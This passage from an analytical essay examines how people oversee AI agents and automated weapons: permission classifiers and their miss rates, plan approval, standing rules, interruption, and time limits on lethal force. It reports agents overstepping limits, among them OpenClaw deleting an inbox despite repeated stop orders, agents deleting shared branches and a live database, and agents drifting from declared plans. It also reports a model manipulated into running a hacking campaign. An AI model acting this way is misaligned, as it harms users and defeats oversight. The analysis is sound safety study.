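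OpenAI has a similar reviewer for its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustration from internal use covering 10,000 actions. Of these, 9,280 stayed within preset limits and needed no approval. The reviewer approved 713 of the remaining 720 and refused 7. The agent found a safer way to continue after 4 of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other 3. Under manual approval, the user would have been asked to approve all 720 actions.

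Fewer prompts don't guarantee better answers. Three prompts are much easier to take seriously than 720, but they may be harder to judge. In Yan's experiment, a model cleared 8 of the 18 actions for a second group of 44 people and left them to review the other 10, including all 7 that went too far. They blocked 53.9% of those seven, no better than the people who reviewed everything. The test was too short to show whether fewer prompts would help someone who has been approving actions all day.

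### How often the classifier is wrong

Anthropic first published error rates for the classifier in March 2026. On 10,000 real actions by agents working for its employees, the classifier blocked 0.4% of the harmless ones. On 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, it missed 17%. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The fast first check alone missed only 6.6% of those cases, but it blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. The second check removed most of the false blocks but also let through some dangerous actions that the first had caught.

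In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change, and the agent might then overwrite the change's shared history, which the user had not asked it to do.

Anthropic wrote that the classifier is arguably a step backwards for anyone who carefully approves every action. Its later experiment suggests that few people review that carefully. In August, it reported that the classifier's miss rate on a set of artificial attacks had fallen from 12% to 7% after improvements. OpenAI's reviewer missed about 10% of artificial cases of an agent going too far.

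These are the companies' own figures, and an independent test in November produced far worse ones. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave Claude Code, Codex and Alibaba's Qwen Code 128 deliberately vague tasks. A typical task was to delete old files from a range of experiments, without saying whose files, and the correct scope was only the user's own. Of the actions that went beyond the correct scope, Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of 24 (54%), Codex's 78 of 84 (93%) and Qwen Code's 28 of 35 (80%). The classifiers also blocked between 10% and 37% of the permitted actions.

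These rates don't describe ordinary use, because the researchers chose tasks likely to cause this kind of mistake. The classifiers also had little chance of judging the actions correctly, because in 132 of the 143 cases the action broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. Using a stronger model did not reliably help.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request that stated its limits, and showed the classifiers the same actions again:

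| Classifier | Out-of-scope actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures come from a repeat of the first test, and the classifiers were not fully consistent between the two. Claude Code's classifier approved 13 of the 24 actions the first time and 16 the second.

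Some mistakes remained because of missing information. A command to cancel a job may contain only the job's number, while the owner's name appears in the results of an earlier command. In a separate comparison across several models, Yang and colleagues found that models that knew the limits approved 60% of out-of-scope cancellations when they could not see earlier results, and 4% when they could. Claude Code hides those results from its classifier, partly to keep hostile text away from it, but this also removes information that helps the classifier catch such commands.

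Nobody has tested how well people would judge the same actions. A user who knows that the other files belong to a colleague might refuse at once if the prompt names the owner. But the user's knowledge helped more when the agents had it from the start. When they restarted the tasks with the limits stated, none proposed an out-of-scope action in 384 runs. The researchers took those limits from the answer key, so the limits were complete and correct, which a busy user's instructions often won't be.

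Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, and users can always require a prompt for particular actions. A person who sees only those few prompts at least has time to check what each action would do.

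## Is it better to approve an agent's plan or set rules in advance?

When a person reviews only an agent's high-stakes actions, the decision still comes just before each action. The person can also decide earlier, by approving a plan or writing rules, or later, by stopping the agent while it works. These options leave different things to the machine:

| Where the person decides | What the person settles | What is left to the machine |
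|---|---|---|
| The plan | The goal and main steps of one task | The individual commands, and anything the plan doesn't mention |
| The standing rule | Whether a class of actions may happen, in any task | Which permitted actions to take, and often which class an action belongs to |
| Interruption | Whether work already under way should continue | Everything until the person steps in |

### What a yes to a plan covers

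Claude Code can present a plan before it starts a task. Anthropic reports that users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Users who reject plans this often are probably reading them, which suggests that they pay closer attention to plans than to requests to approve single actions.

A 39% rejection rate for plans doesn't show that approving plans is safer. Users may see one plan and then dozens of prompts, and so have more time to review the plan than each prompt. A plan also describes an approach in ordinary language, and programmers may reject it because they prefer a different method or forgot to mention a requirement. If one plan in a hundred is dangerous and users reject 39, at least 38 of those rejections have some other cause, and users could still miss the dangerous plan. To find out how many dangerous plans users catch, researchers would have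 to insert dangerous steps into plans, as Anthropic did with dangerous commands in prompts.

In *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), 248 people worked with an agent that planned everyday tasks and then carried them out in a simulation. The agent did well when the plan was good and people stepped in where necessary during execution. But people easily misjudged how far to trust the agent when a plan only looked plausible.

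A plan can also be too vague for approval to mean much. In an example Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches". Branches are parallel versions of a software project. Some exist only on a programmer's own computer, and others are on a server shared with colleagues. The agent listed the branches on the server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern. The user may have meant only the ones on their own computer.

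The user had agreed to a clean-up, and the agent treated that agreement as permission for an irreversible deletion. A plan containing the line "remove old branches" would not have helped, because the user would have approved that too. The line fails the separation condition because it covers both deleting the user's own finished work, which is better than doing nothing, and deleting a colleague's unfinished work, which is much worse.

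Approval covers the deletion only if the plan states which branches the agent will delete, where they are, whether they contain work that exists nowhere else and whether anyone could restore them. It might read: "I will delete the 14 branches listed below from this computer. The main version already contains all their changes. I will leave the shared server alone. If a branch has changed since I made this list, I will keep it and tell you." The user can check and approve this plan without knowing which commands the agent will use.

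The plan also has to name things the agent would otherwise guess. In another of Anthropic's examples, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent picked the running job with the most similar name, which might have belonged to someone else. Anthropic tells its classifier to treat whatever the agent chooses by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise. Only steps that could do lasting harm need this much detail, because a plan that included it for every step would take as long to read as the prompts it replaces.

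Even a precise plan helps only if the agent follows it. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, had three language models write plans, then passed each plan to an ordinary agent program, which picks one action at a time. The agents completed the planned steps in order in 12% to 68% of runs, depending on the model and the type of task. They followed longer plans less often. When fixing real software bugs, one of the models, Qwen3.6, kept to 22% of its plans with four or five steps and 6% of those with eight to ten.

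Some of these departures were probably sensible, since an agent learns things while working that it didn't know when it wrote the plan. But the test allowed any number of extra actions between the planned steps, so an agent could complete every approved step, delete a shared branch along the way and still pass.

Oota and colleagues then used programs that made the agents stick to the type of plan they had chosen, such as a fixed sequence or a set of subgoals. The success rate rose from 48% to 92% on simulated household tasks and from 36% to 44% on software bugs, so holding an agent to its plan doesn't have to make it less capable. But these programs only control how the agent moves from step to step, so it can still choose a harmful command within a step. To keep the agent off the shared server, the user needs a rule that blocks commands sent there.

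### Rules that postpone the decision

Yan also tested whether non-programmers can write such rules, using the same simulated day, in which seven of the 18 actions went too far. Of the 113 participants, 35 wrote rules before the day began, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four classes of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

The people with rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than those asked to approve each action, with a plausible range of 8.1 to 32.1 points. They saw about 11 prompts instead of 18. But including the time to write the rules, they spent 129 seconds on permissions, compared with 142 seconds for the other group, and that difference could be due to chance. The rules might save time over a longer period, because people write them only once.

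Most of the rules left the decision for later. Of the 140 rules, 114 were "ask", 16 were "never" and 10 were "allow", and 16 of the 35 people chose "ask" for all four classes. These people faced 245 actions that went too far. The "never" rules blocked 31 and the "allow" rules let 15 through. The other 199 led to prompts, and people approved 133 of them.

"Allow" and "never" rules settle in advance whether an agent may act. An "ask" rule only postpones that decision, so the person still has to judge each action when it comes up, which is what rules were supposed to avoid.

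This explains why the rules helped so little, but not why people with rules did worse than people without them. People with rules approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% for people who were asked about every action. Some gap is expected, because "never" rules kept people from being asked about some actions they would have refused. But that can't fully explain the worse results, because the 20-point difference counts all seven actions for everyone, including those the rules blocked.

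People who had set rules may have assumed that anything still reaching them was probably fine, but Yan's data can't show whether they did. Just over half of the rule writers joined after random assignment had ended. Excluding them widened the gap to 25 points.

People had some reason to choose "ask". The day's tasks required some spending, messages and deletions, so "never" would have blocked useful work. A general rule about spending would apply equally to the airport ride the user requested and the $25 lounge pass the agent added, but a rule allowing payments of up to $40 to one taxi company would separate them. People could have chosen "never" for reading private information without blocking useful work, because every such action in the experiment went too far. But they could not know this in advance, and 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask" there too.

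Programmers often set rules that allow too much. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Five percent allowed any command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python. The second kind of rule is nearly as broad as the first, because a Python program can also delete files or send data elsewhere. Both approve nearly every command in advance. Claude Code ignores such broad rules while its classifier is on.

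Yan suggests that software could detect repeated answers and propose a narrower rule for the user to confirm, such as always allowing messages to one particular person. However, Salerno and colleagues warn that users may approve repeatedly because they are tired or facing a deadline, so their approvals may not show what they want. The software could then turn careless clicks into a permanent rule. The confirmation step protects against this only if people read it more carefully than the earlier prompts. They might do so because it is one question instead of many, especially if it shows examples of what the rule would allow.

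Rules also need something to enforce them. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent systems in commercial or public use as of April 2026. Sixteen let users limit where the agent can act, for example to certain folders or networks. Fifteen prompted users for approval during the work, and 14 let users write policies. Many of those policies are ordinary text that the agent reads, which Wang and colleagues compare to asking the agent "to promise to behave". Compliance then depends on the model that the policy is meant to restrain.

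A limit on folders is stronger, because the operating system can refuse access whatever the model does. But such limits tend to widen, because each click on "always allow" adds to what the agent may do. Wang and colleagues found no system with a principled way to narrow them again. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database in July 2025, and they trace this to settings that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

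Wang and colleagues found no deployed system that used a model to check each action against the user's purpose, and they took this as a sign that human decisions are more reliable. That argument was soon out of date, because Anthropic's classifier, which does roughly this kind of check, became the default in Claude Code four months later.

Rules about consequences, such as "never delete anything", are harder to enforce than limits on folders because some software must first work out which actions delete things. Yan built a program that sorts an agent's tools into such classes. In a simulation, a "never" rule failed to stop 14% of the tools that it should have covered. (The experiment with people used classes that Yan had checked by hand, so this did not cause the poor results.)

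### Stopping an agent at work

Many experienced users turn off approval prompts and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users of Claude Code approved all actions automatically in about 20% of sessions, while people with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn is a stretch of work that ends when the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

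Anthropic concludes that people move from approving actions to monitoring the agent, and that good oversight does not require approving everything. That may be right, but interruptions may also rise simply because users who have turned off approval prompts can no longer redirect the agent by refusing an action, so they have to interrupt it. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks.

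In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, people most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Few of the common reasons had to do with danger, so these figures don't show how much harm interruptions prevented.

Interrupting an agent in time also depends on how long it works and whether anyone is watching. Half of all turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but by early January 2026 one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. A user who watches for that long loses much of the time the agent was supposed to save.

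People may not have to watch an agent constantly if it stops to ask questions. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic cautions that Claude Code may not stop at the right moments.

People also combine these methods. In Salerno and colleagues' October 2026 survey of software practitioners, 69% said they interrupt or redirect agents, 52% check the result at the end and 51% set limits beforehand. Forty percent let the agent run with little active monitoring. How closely they watch depends partly on how much time they have. One interviewee with three hours until a deadline planned to read nothing, test the result and ship it.

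Another interviewee refused several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and continued with a different approach. The interviewee couldn't tell whether the new approach respected the earlier refusals. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to choose between refusing one action and ruling out an entire approach. For example, a user could forbid an agent only from reading the password file, or from doing anything that requires the password.

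In February 2026, the open-source agent OpenClaw began deleting emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, although she had asked it only to suggest which ones to archive or delete, and to do nothing until she told it to. A screenshot described by Willison (2026) shows that at 6:00 pm she asked what it was doing, at 6:01 she wrote "Do not do that", at 6:02 she told it to stop, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept going. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* reported that she had to run to her computer and end the processes by hand.

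Her order to wait had worked on a small test inbox. The real inbox was large enough to fill the model's *context window*, the amount of text the model can take into account at once. The software then condensed the earlier conversation to make room and lost the order. Yue called it a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world’s largest tech gathering is talking about ‘accountability laundering’*).

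Yue had asked for prior approval, but only in the conversation, and nothing outside the model blocked the deletions. Her orders to stop had a similar weakness. Readers told her that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop", but she had worded her messages differently.

Soon afterwards, OpenClaw (2026) added "stop openclaw" and "do not do that" to the phrases that halt the agent. A phrase works only if it is the whole message, and someone in a panic can easily type something that isn't on the list. A button that ends the process would be safer because it would not depend on wording.

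Even a reliable stop button can't prevent a single command from deleting forty branches in a second, though it can cut short a long series of deletions. Interruption is therefore most useful when harm builds up slowly or someone can repair it.

### Sorting actions before the work starts

These methods work best for different kinds of action, so it makes sense to sort the actions first. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (Huang and Zhou, 2026) describes an approval gate that blocks forbidden actions, lets low-risk ones through and sends the rest to a person. The paper sorts actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do, which depends largely on how many people and systems they affect.

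Suppose an office manager tells an agent: "The shared drive is full. Archive what we no longer need and let people know." The manager, or whoever set up the agent, could sort the likely actions as follows:

| Action | Can someone undo it? | Whom does it affect? | Human decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| List files, sizes and dates | It changes nothing | Nobody | A rule allows it |
| Move the manager's own old files to an archive | Yes | The manager | A rule allows it, and the manager can interrupt or check the log |
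| Move colleagues' old files to the archive | Yes, but a colleague may need a file first | The colleagues | The manager approves a plan that names the folders and a cut-off date |
| Permanently delete duplicate videos | No | Anyone who still needs them | The manager approves the exact list of files |
| Email all 200 employees | No | The whole company | The manager approves the text and the recipients |
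| Share a folder outside the company | Not once someone has copied it | Employees and customers | A rule forbids it |

If the agent takes 500 actions, 300 of them might only list files, 198 might move files, one might delete the videos and one might send the email. If the agent asked before every change, the manager would get 200 prompts. With the actions sorted, the manager answers three questions, about the plan, the deletion and the email, and has time to think about each.

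Real tasks may also contain few irreversible actions. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public programming interface are irreversible. The estimate is rough because a model classified each action in isolation, often without enough information to tell whether it was real or part of a test.

The manager could also change the means by having the agent move the duplicate videos to separate storage for thirty days. Someone could then still restore them, and the permanent deletion could wait until it is clear whether anyone missed them. This requires space elsewhere, since the shared drive is full. For actions that people can undo, Yan suggests a short countdown during which the user can cancel, which would be a veto window.

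Whether someone can undo an action depends on the circumstances as well as the command. Moving a spreadsheet back the next morning doesn't help if the payroll program needed it at midnight. Reading a file doesn't change it, but the agent could later quote an employee's salary in the email to all staff. So the manager has to check the finished email even though a rule allowed every step that went into it. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether someone can undo an action and how, which would spare the user from guessing.

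The sorting can also be too coarse or too fine. If the table put all file moves in one row, the manager would have to either approve harmless moves or let the agent move colleagues' files without asking. Huang and Zhou point out that with fifty rows, keeping the classification up to date becomes a burden.

The agent should not be the only thing enforcing the table, since it might misread an instruction or lose it, as Yue's agent did. The company can give the agent an account without permission to delete files permanently or share them outside the company, so those actions fail whatever the model tries. Anthropic does something similar with its classifier, which should never approve sending code or passwords to outsiders. A user who wants to send them has to switch off the classifier or run the command personally.

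Some actions won't fit any of the rows. The agent might find that a forgotten program is filling the drive with log files, and propose shutting it down. In Yan's experiment, actions outside the four classes went ahead automatically. In this case, it is safer for the agent to wait for the manager, because the drive can stay full until the morning.

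## What can be done when there is no time to ask a person?

The office manager's agent can wait until morning for an answer, but a warship with a missile seconds away can't. When there is too little time to ask a person, people can still keep some control by deciding in advance or by making more time for the decision.

### What a standing authorisation has to settle

A standing authorisation replaces many live answers with one early answer, so it has to settle whatever a person would otherwise have judged on the spot. Suppose the commander of a coastal air base lets an automatic gun shoot down drones overnight. The order needs six parts:

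| What to settle | In the commander's order | What can go wrong if it is too loose |
|---|---|---|
| Class of situation | Unidentified drones flying towards the fuel store faster than 15 metres a second | The class includes friendly aircraft, as Patriot's missile profile included the Tornado |
| Permitted means | Jam the drone's radio first, then fire, and only out to sea | Rounds hit something behind the target, as they did on USS Iwo Jima |
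| Place | Within two kilometres of the fuel store | The gun brings down a drone over the next town |
| Duration | From ten tonight until five tomorrow morning | The facts change, as when a cleaner enters the locked server room |
| Error balance | A wrongful shot counts as five times worse than a missed attack | An engineer settles the balance unknowingly by setting a sensor threshold |
| Who may change it | The commander or one named deputy | Someone on the night shift widens the order under pressure |

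Tightening the order can leave gaps in the defence. If it covers only drones faster than 15 metres a second, an attacker can fly one at 14, and the base then depends on whoever is awake to respond. An early end time makes the commander review the facts before renewing the order, but a commander who renews the same order every evening may begin to do so without checking them.

The gun's software must not be able to widen the order either. In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Burak Oktenli, who studies authority over autonomous systems, describes how attackers convinced an AI model that it was in an authorised defensive exercise. The model then carried out most of a hacking campaign against roughly thirty organisations. Oktenli concludes that a mechanism outside the model should check whether each action is authorised, because an attacker can't persuade it. This works well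 for limits the mechanism can measure independently, such as the time or the direction of the gun. It won't help if the order permits firing at hostile drones and the model has mistaken a friendly drone for a hostile one.

Oktenli argues more broadly for deciding early in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked* (2026), using the American raid on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025. Planners had spent years matching a 30,000-pound bomb to particular bunkers, and the crews dropped fourteen of the bombs in about 25 minutes. Oktenli distinguishes this kind of scripted raid from *pre-delegation*, in which a commander on the spot may choose to use force within set rules. The raid is therefore limited evidence about standing authorisations, because its targets were named and could all be checked beforehand, whereas the base commander's order covers drones that nobody has seen yet.

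### Situations nobody foresaw

Michael Santoro, a professor of management, argued at the Modern War Institute that a last-minute human override is least reliable when lives are at stake, which is when many people feel most strongly that a human should make the final decision. In Santoro's example, soldiers have heard that an attacker may be using a white van, and a white van appears. They have to judge it by its movements, its timing and how far it departs from local habits. Santoro argues that if those cues are systematic enough to guide a soldier, a designer can in principle build them into a model, and that if they aren't, the soldier is relying on intuition under stress.

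Either way, somebody has to weigh the risk of missing a threat against the risk of killing someone wrongly. Santoro wants that balance set in advance, through doctrine and rules that senior people are accountable for. This part of the argument is convincing, because how many missed attacks would justify destroying one harmless van is a question of values, and a soldier can't settle it by watching the van cover its last hundred metres. The balance also shouldn't differ between neighbouring checkpoints because one soldier has slept badly.

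But applying the balance also requires an estimate of how likely the van is to be hostile, and unforeseen situations can make that estimate badly wrong. If a wedding party approaches the checkpoint in a convoy of eight hired white vans, a model trained on earlier attacks might rate the convoy as extremely dangerous. The balance would still be sound, but the model would be applying it to a wrong estimate.

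Santoro replies to this objection that if a situation is too novel for a model with extensive data, a single person under pressure is unlikely to do better. That holds if the person knows no more than the system, as Santoro assumes. But a soldier who can hear music and see ribbons on the car bonnets knows more than the system. A designer could add ribbons to the model, but would first have to anticipate weddings. People can also recognise that something doesn't fit, as Petrov did, though the crew of the Vincennes did not.

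The commander can therefore set the error balance for unforeseen situations, but can't promise that the system will estimate the threat correctly in them. The order has to state what happens when a situation falls outside its class, or when the system can't determine whether it does.

Santoro would still have people watch the system for signs of a general failure, such as a drift in what it attacks. This is useful but slow, so it protects later victims better than the first ones. Suppose the gun normally makes one wrongful shot in a hundred, and a fault raises that to five. Even someone who learned the truth about every shot would have a 36% chance of seeing no mistake in the first twenty shots after the fault.

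### What the system should do if nobody answers

A designer can work out the best default on silence from the same q, F and M as in the comparison between human approval and automatic action: the chance that the threat is real, the harm from a false action and the harm from a missed threat. Acting has an expected harm of (1 − q)F and doing nothing has one of qM, so acting is better when

q > F / (F + M).

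If a false action is five times as bad as a missed threat (F = 5, M = 1), the system should act without a reply only when the threat is more than 83% likely to be real. If a missed threat is four times as bad as a false action, as it might be for a car's emergency brake, the threshold falls to 20%. If a false action is a hundred times as bad as a missed threat, it rises to 99%.

The q in this rule is the chance that the threat is real given that nobody has answered, and silence can itself be evidence. Suppose 40 of 100 alarms at the air base are real. Attackers jam the link to the commander in half of the real cases, and the link fails by chance in 5% of the false ones. Then 20 real alarms and 3 false ones go unanswered, so an unanswered alarm is 87% likely to be real and the gun should fire. If lightning causes most false alarms and also knocks out the link, the same reasoning can give the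 opposite result. An enemy could also exploit a gun that fires because the link is down, by jamming the link just as a friendly drone comes home.

Oktenli proposes a simpler default, in which the system would wait for a limited period before a high-stakes action and abort if no authorisation arrived in that time. This treats q in the rule as never high enough to justify acting without an answer. That is usually right for a strike on a building, because killing the wrong people is irreversible and a building that is a real target will generally still be there in an hour.

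Abort-by-default does badly where inaction causes the harm. If no one answered, a defibrillator would withhold the shock and a ship's gun would not fire at an incoming missile. An enemy could also disable the system by jamming the link. Oktenli softens the proposal by tying human approval to the stakes, so that a system could reposition itself or collect more sensor data alone. But the stakes of interception can be high in both directions, because firing may kill a friendly pilot and holding fire may kill the crew. The scale has to count the harm from waiting as well as the harm from acting, or it would send such a case to a person who can't answer in time.

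"Abort" also needs a definition, because a machine may keep moving when its software takes no new action. Uber's test car in Tempe, for example, kept driving when nobody intervened.

### Holding actions

There is sometimes an option between acting and doing nothing, a *holding action* that slows the harm, can be undone, and leaves the main decision open. In the server room, the controller could close the flaps, cut the power to the racks and sound a warning inside. With less air and no power to the racks, the fire might spread more slowly, and the guard would have longer to look for the cleaner before deciding on the gas. A bank does something similar when it delays a suspicious transfer for a few hours instead of refusing it.

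A holding action is most useful when acting and not acting have similar expected harm. With F = 5, M = 1 and the threat 83% likely to be real, both have an expected harm of about 0.83. Suppose holding does 0.1 of harm and gives a person time to decide correctly nine times out of ten, whether or not the threat is real. The expected harm falls to 0.1 + 0.1 × (0.83 + 0.83), or about 0.27. If the threat is only 5% likely to be real, doing nothing has an expected harm of 0.05, which is less than the harm done by holding. Acting has the same expected harm of 0.05 when the threat is 99% likely to be real.

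Some steps seem to keep a decision open but actually settle it. The officer who had the Patriot launchers made ready in 2003 thought of this as preparation, but the missiles launched. Other steps keep the decision open but cause more damage than their designers expect, as when a delayed payment makes a family lose the house they were buying. A hold also needs a way to end. If nobody reviews the bank's queue, a transfer that software paused for two hours stays paused, and the software has in effect refused it.

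For a shell already in the air, there is usually nothing to hold. The remaining hope is to have known about it sooner.

### Making the window longer

Moving a sensor can add minutes. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the earth hides a low-flying missile until it is close. If a radar stands a metres above the sea and the missile flies at m metres, the radar can first detect it at a distance of about

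4.12 × (√a + √m) kilometres.

A ship's radar mounted 20 metres above the sea can detect a missile flying at 5 metres from about 28 kilometres away. At 300 metres a second, the missile arrives 92 seconds later. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could in principle detect it from 235 kilometres, which would give someone on the ship 13 minutes to call other units and ask whose missile it is. In practice, a small object over rough water may be hard to detect at that distance, and most of the extra time is lost if the aircraft's data take ten minutes to reach the ship.

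Faster machines can help for the same reason. The head of Air Force Special Operations Command credited AI with getting threat information to aircrews in two or three seconds instead of twenty or thirty minutes, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026). The crew can use the time saved to change course or to think.

Financial markets make time by pausing trading for everyone at once. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed within minutes as automated traders sold to one another. At 2:45:28 pm, the Chicago Mercantile Exchange's computers paused trading for five seconds in the main contract that tracks the S&P 500 share index. Selling pressure eased, buyers came in, and the price began to recover soon after trading resumed. Trading in many individual shares continued during the pause, and some kept falling until they sold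 for a cent.

Longer halts give people time to deliberate. If the S&P 500 falls 7% during the day, American exchanges stop trading shares for fifteen minutes. They stop again at 13%, and a fall of 20% ends trading for the day. Trading stopped at the 7% limit four times in March 2020. A halt can also make a panic worse, because traders who expect one may rush to sell before it begins. In January 2016, China introduced halts at falls of 5% and 7%. On the fourth day, shares fell through both limits within half an hour of the opening, and regulators suspended the scheme that evening.

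An exchange can halt trading for everyone because every trade passes through it. No such authority can pause both sides of a battle, but one side can still stop itself. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) criticises the Pentagon for having no rule that requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Such a rule would work somewhat like a trading halt triggered by civilian deaths. It couldn't prevent the first mistaken strike, but it could stop another based on the same faulty data.

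### A five-second minimum

*Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* (policy analyst Jacqueline Viteznik, Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026) asks Congress to require at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. The minimum would apply by default to attacks on people and on platforms such as ships or vehicles. It would not apply to systems that shoot down incoming rockets, shells and other munitions, some of which have only milliseconds to respond. Commanders could waive the minimum for operational need or require a longer delay.

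Viteznik derives the lower end from studies of drivers taking over from automated cars. Drivers with less than roughly three seconds can't build even minimal awareness of the situation, and awareness keeps improving up to about seven seconds. For the upper end, Viteznik cites research in which soldiers got worse at identifying targets when position updates on a display were delayed by about ten seconds. Five seconds falls between the three-second and ten-second figures.

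The driving studies suggest, if anything, a longer minimum, since drivers in one experiment still had low awareness after seven seconds. A driver also needs only to look up at the road, whereas an operator may have to ask another unit what it can see. The case for the ten-second limit is even weaker, because that research concerns an out-of-date display. If the display keeps updating while the operator thinks, the pause doesn't make the information older. Waiting can do harm, but that research doesn't measure it.

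Viteznik's main historical case is the Tornado shootdown, though Viteznik concedes that five seconds might not have saved the aircraft. The proposal probably would not have applied, because it exempts incoming munitions and the crew thought they were firing at an incoming missile. It probably would not have applied ten days later either, when Patriot mistook an F/A-18 for a ballistic missile. Under such an exemption, a person can lose the time to question a target because the machine has mislabeled it.

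Americans for Responsible Innovation takes seriously the objection that if China or Russia builds weapons that fire at machine speed, a side that waits five seconds may lose. Viteznik answers that American systems already operate with delays, and that Aegis and Patriot leave their supervisors a few seconds. But those windows are in the low single digits, so some of the systems cited as precedents might not meet the five-second minimum.

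How much a five-second delay matters depends heavily on the target. A fight between two drones may last no longer than that. In Viteznik's opening scene, an attack boat is closing on a group of warships. At 50 knots, the boat covers about 130 metres in five seconds, which would matter only if it were already very close. For a cruise missile that will fly for an hour to reach a building, a five-second delay makes practically no difference.

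The harder objection is that five seconds allows a reaction but little judgement. In that time an operator can read a label, glance at the map and press a button, but not call the neighbouring unit or find out when the target was last photographed. Viteznik calls the five seconds a floor that commanders should build on, but there is some risk that it would become the usual allowance, and that a log showing 5.1 seconds would count as proof of human control.

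A five-second minimum also would not limit how many recommendations one person receives. An operator could receive twelve a minute under the rule and never look away from the screen. A rule that listed the checks a person must complete, and allowed enough time for them, would come closer to protecting judgement, but it would be harder to write because the checks differ from one target to another. The five-second rule might still be worth having as a backstop against systems that leave no time at all.

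### Deadlines that commanders choose

One way to tell what sort of time pressure a person faces is to ask what would happen if they took ten more minutes. If a missile is approaching their ship, it will hit, and nobody on board can change that deadline because it is set by physics. If the target is a parked missile launcher, it may drive off, so the enemy partly sets the deadline. If the target is a warehouse, the attacker will probably only miss a slot in a schedule it set itself.

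Military organisations have worked hard to make targeting decisions faster. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps developed the Maven Smart System, software that collects intelligence and helps people choose targets. With about 20 people, the corps matched the performance of a targeting team from the 2003 Iraq war that was supported by more than 2,000. Army leaders then wanted units to make a thousand good decisions in an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds, including decisions to dismiss a target. If twenty people shared the work equally and did nothing else, each would have 72 seconds per decision.

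CSET, the Georgetown research centre that published Probasco's study, has since suggested that similar software could shorten the 72-hour cycle in which the US military plans its daily air missions. The cycle takes that long because of how staffs work. If software cut it to 24 hours, commanders could either fly sooner or spend the two days saved on checking. The mood at the Pentagon in 2026 favoured speed. Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine* reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth wrote "speed wins" in a memo that January, though the memo was about how quickly to adopt AI, not about individual strikes.

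The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 was the largest test of this approach. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that Maven combined radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture. It identified targets, found the unit best placed to strike each one, and proposed a route and a weapon. After a strike, it could review the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes. Maven therefore proposed how to strike and also supplied many of the options people chose from.

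Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign against Iran, said that humans would always decide "what to shoot and what not to shoot and when to shoot", while AI turned hours or days of work into seconds (DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran*). American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (O'Connor, 2026, *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*), an average of one every 86 seconds. Klare gives a total of more than 13,000 for the first 38 days, which averages about one every four minutes.

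The 86 seconds is an average for the whole force, so it doesn't show how long anyone spent on a decision. A hundred teams working in parallel would have had 144 minutes for each target. Planners may also have reviewed many of the first day's targets weeks earlier. But even if the average was long, some approvals could have taken only a few seconds. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators had an "exceedingly small" amount of time to review the intelligence, but no published figures show how much time they had.

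Some of the hurry had a military reason. Iran launched more than 500 ballistic missiles and 2,000 drones early in the war, and every launcher that survived the first hours could fire again. That reason applies to launchers and the radars that protect them, but much less to buildings. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, which suggests that many of the targets could have waited a few hours in February.

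### The school in Minab

On the first day, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, 120 of them children. Iranian state media put it at 175 or more, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

President Trump said a week later, without giving evidence, that Iran had done it. The next day, the research group Bellingcat said it had authenticated a video of an American-made Tomahawk missile striking next to the school, as ProPublica reported. US officials have since confirmed to several news outlets that American forces were involved. The Pentagon had still not published its findings by late November.

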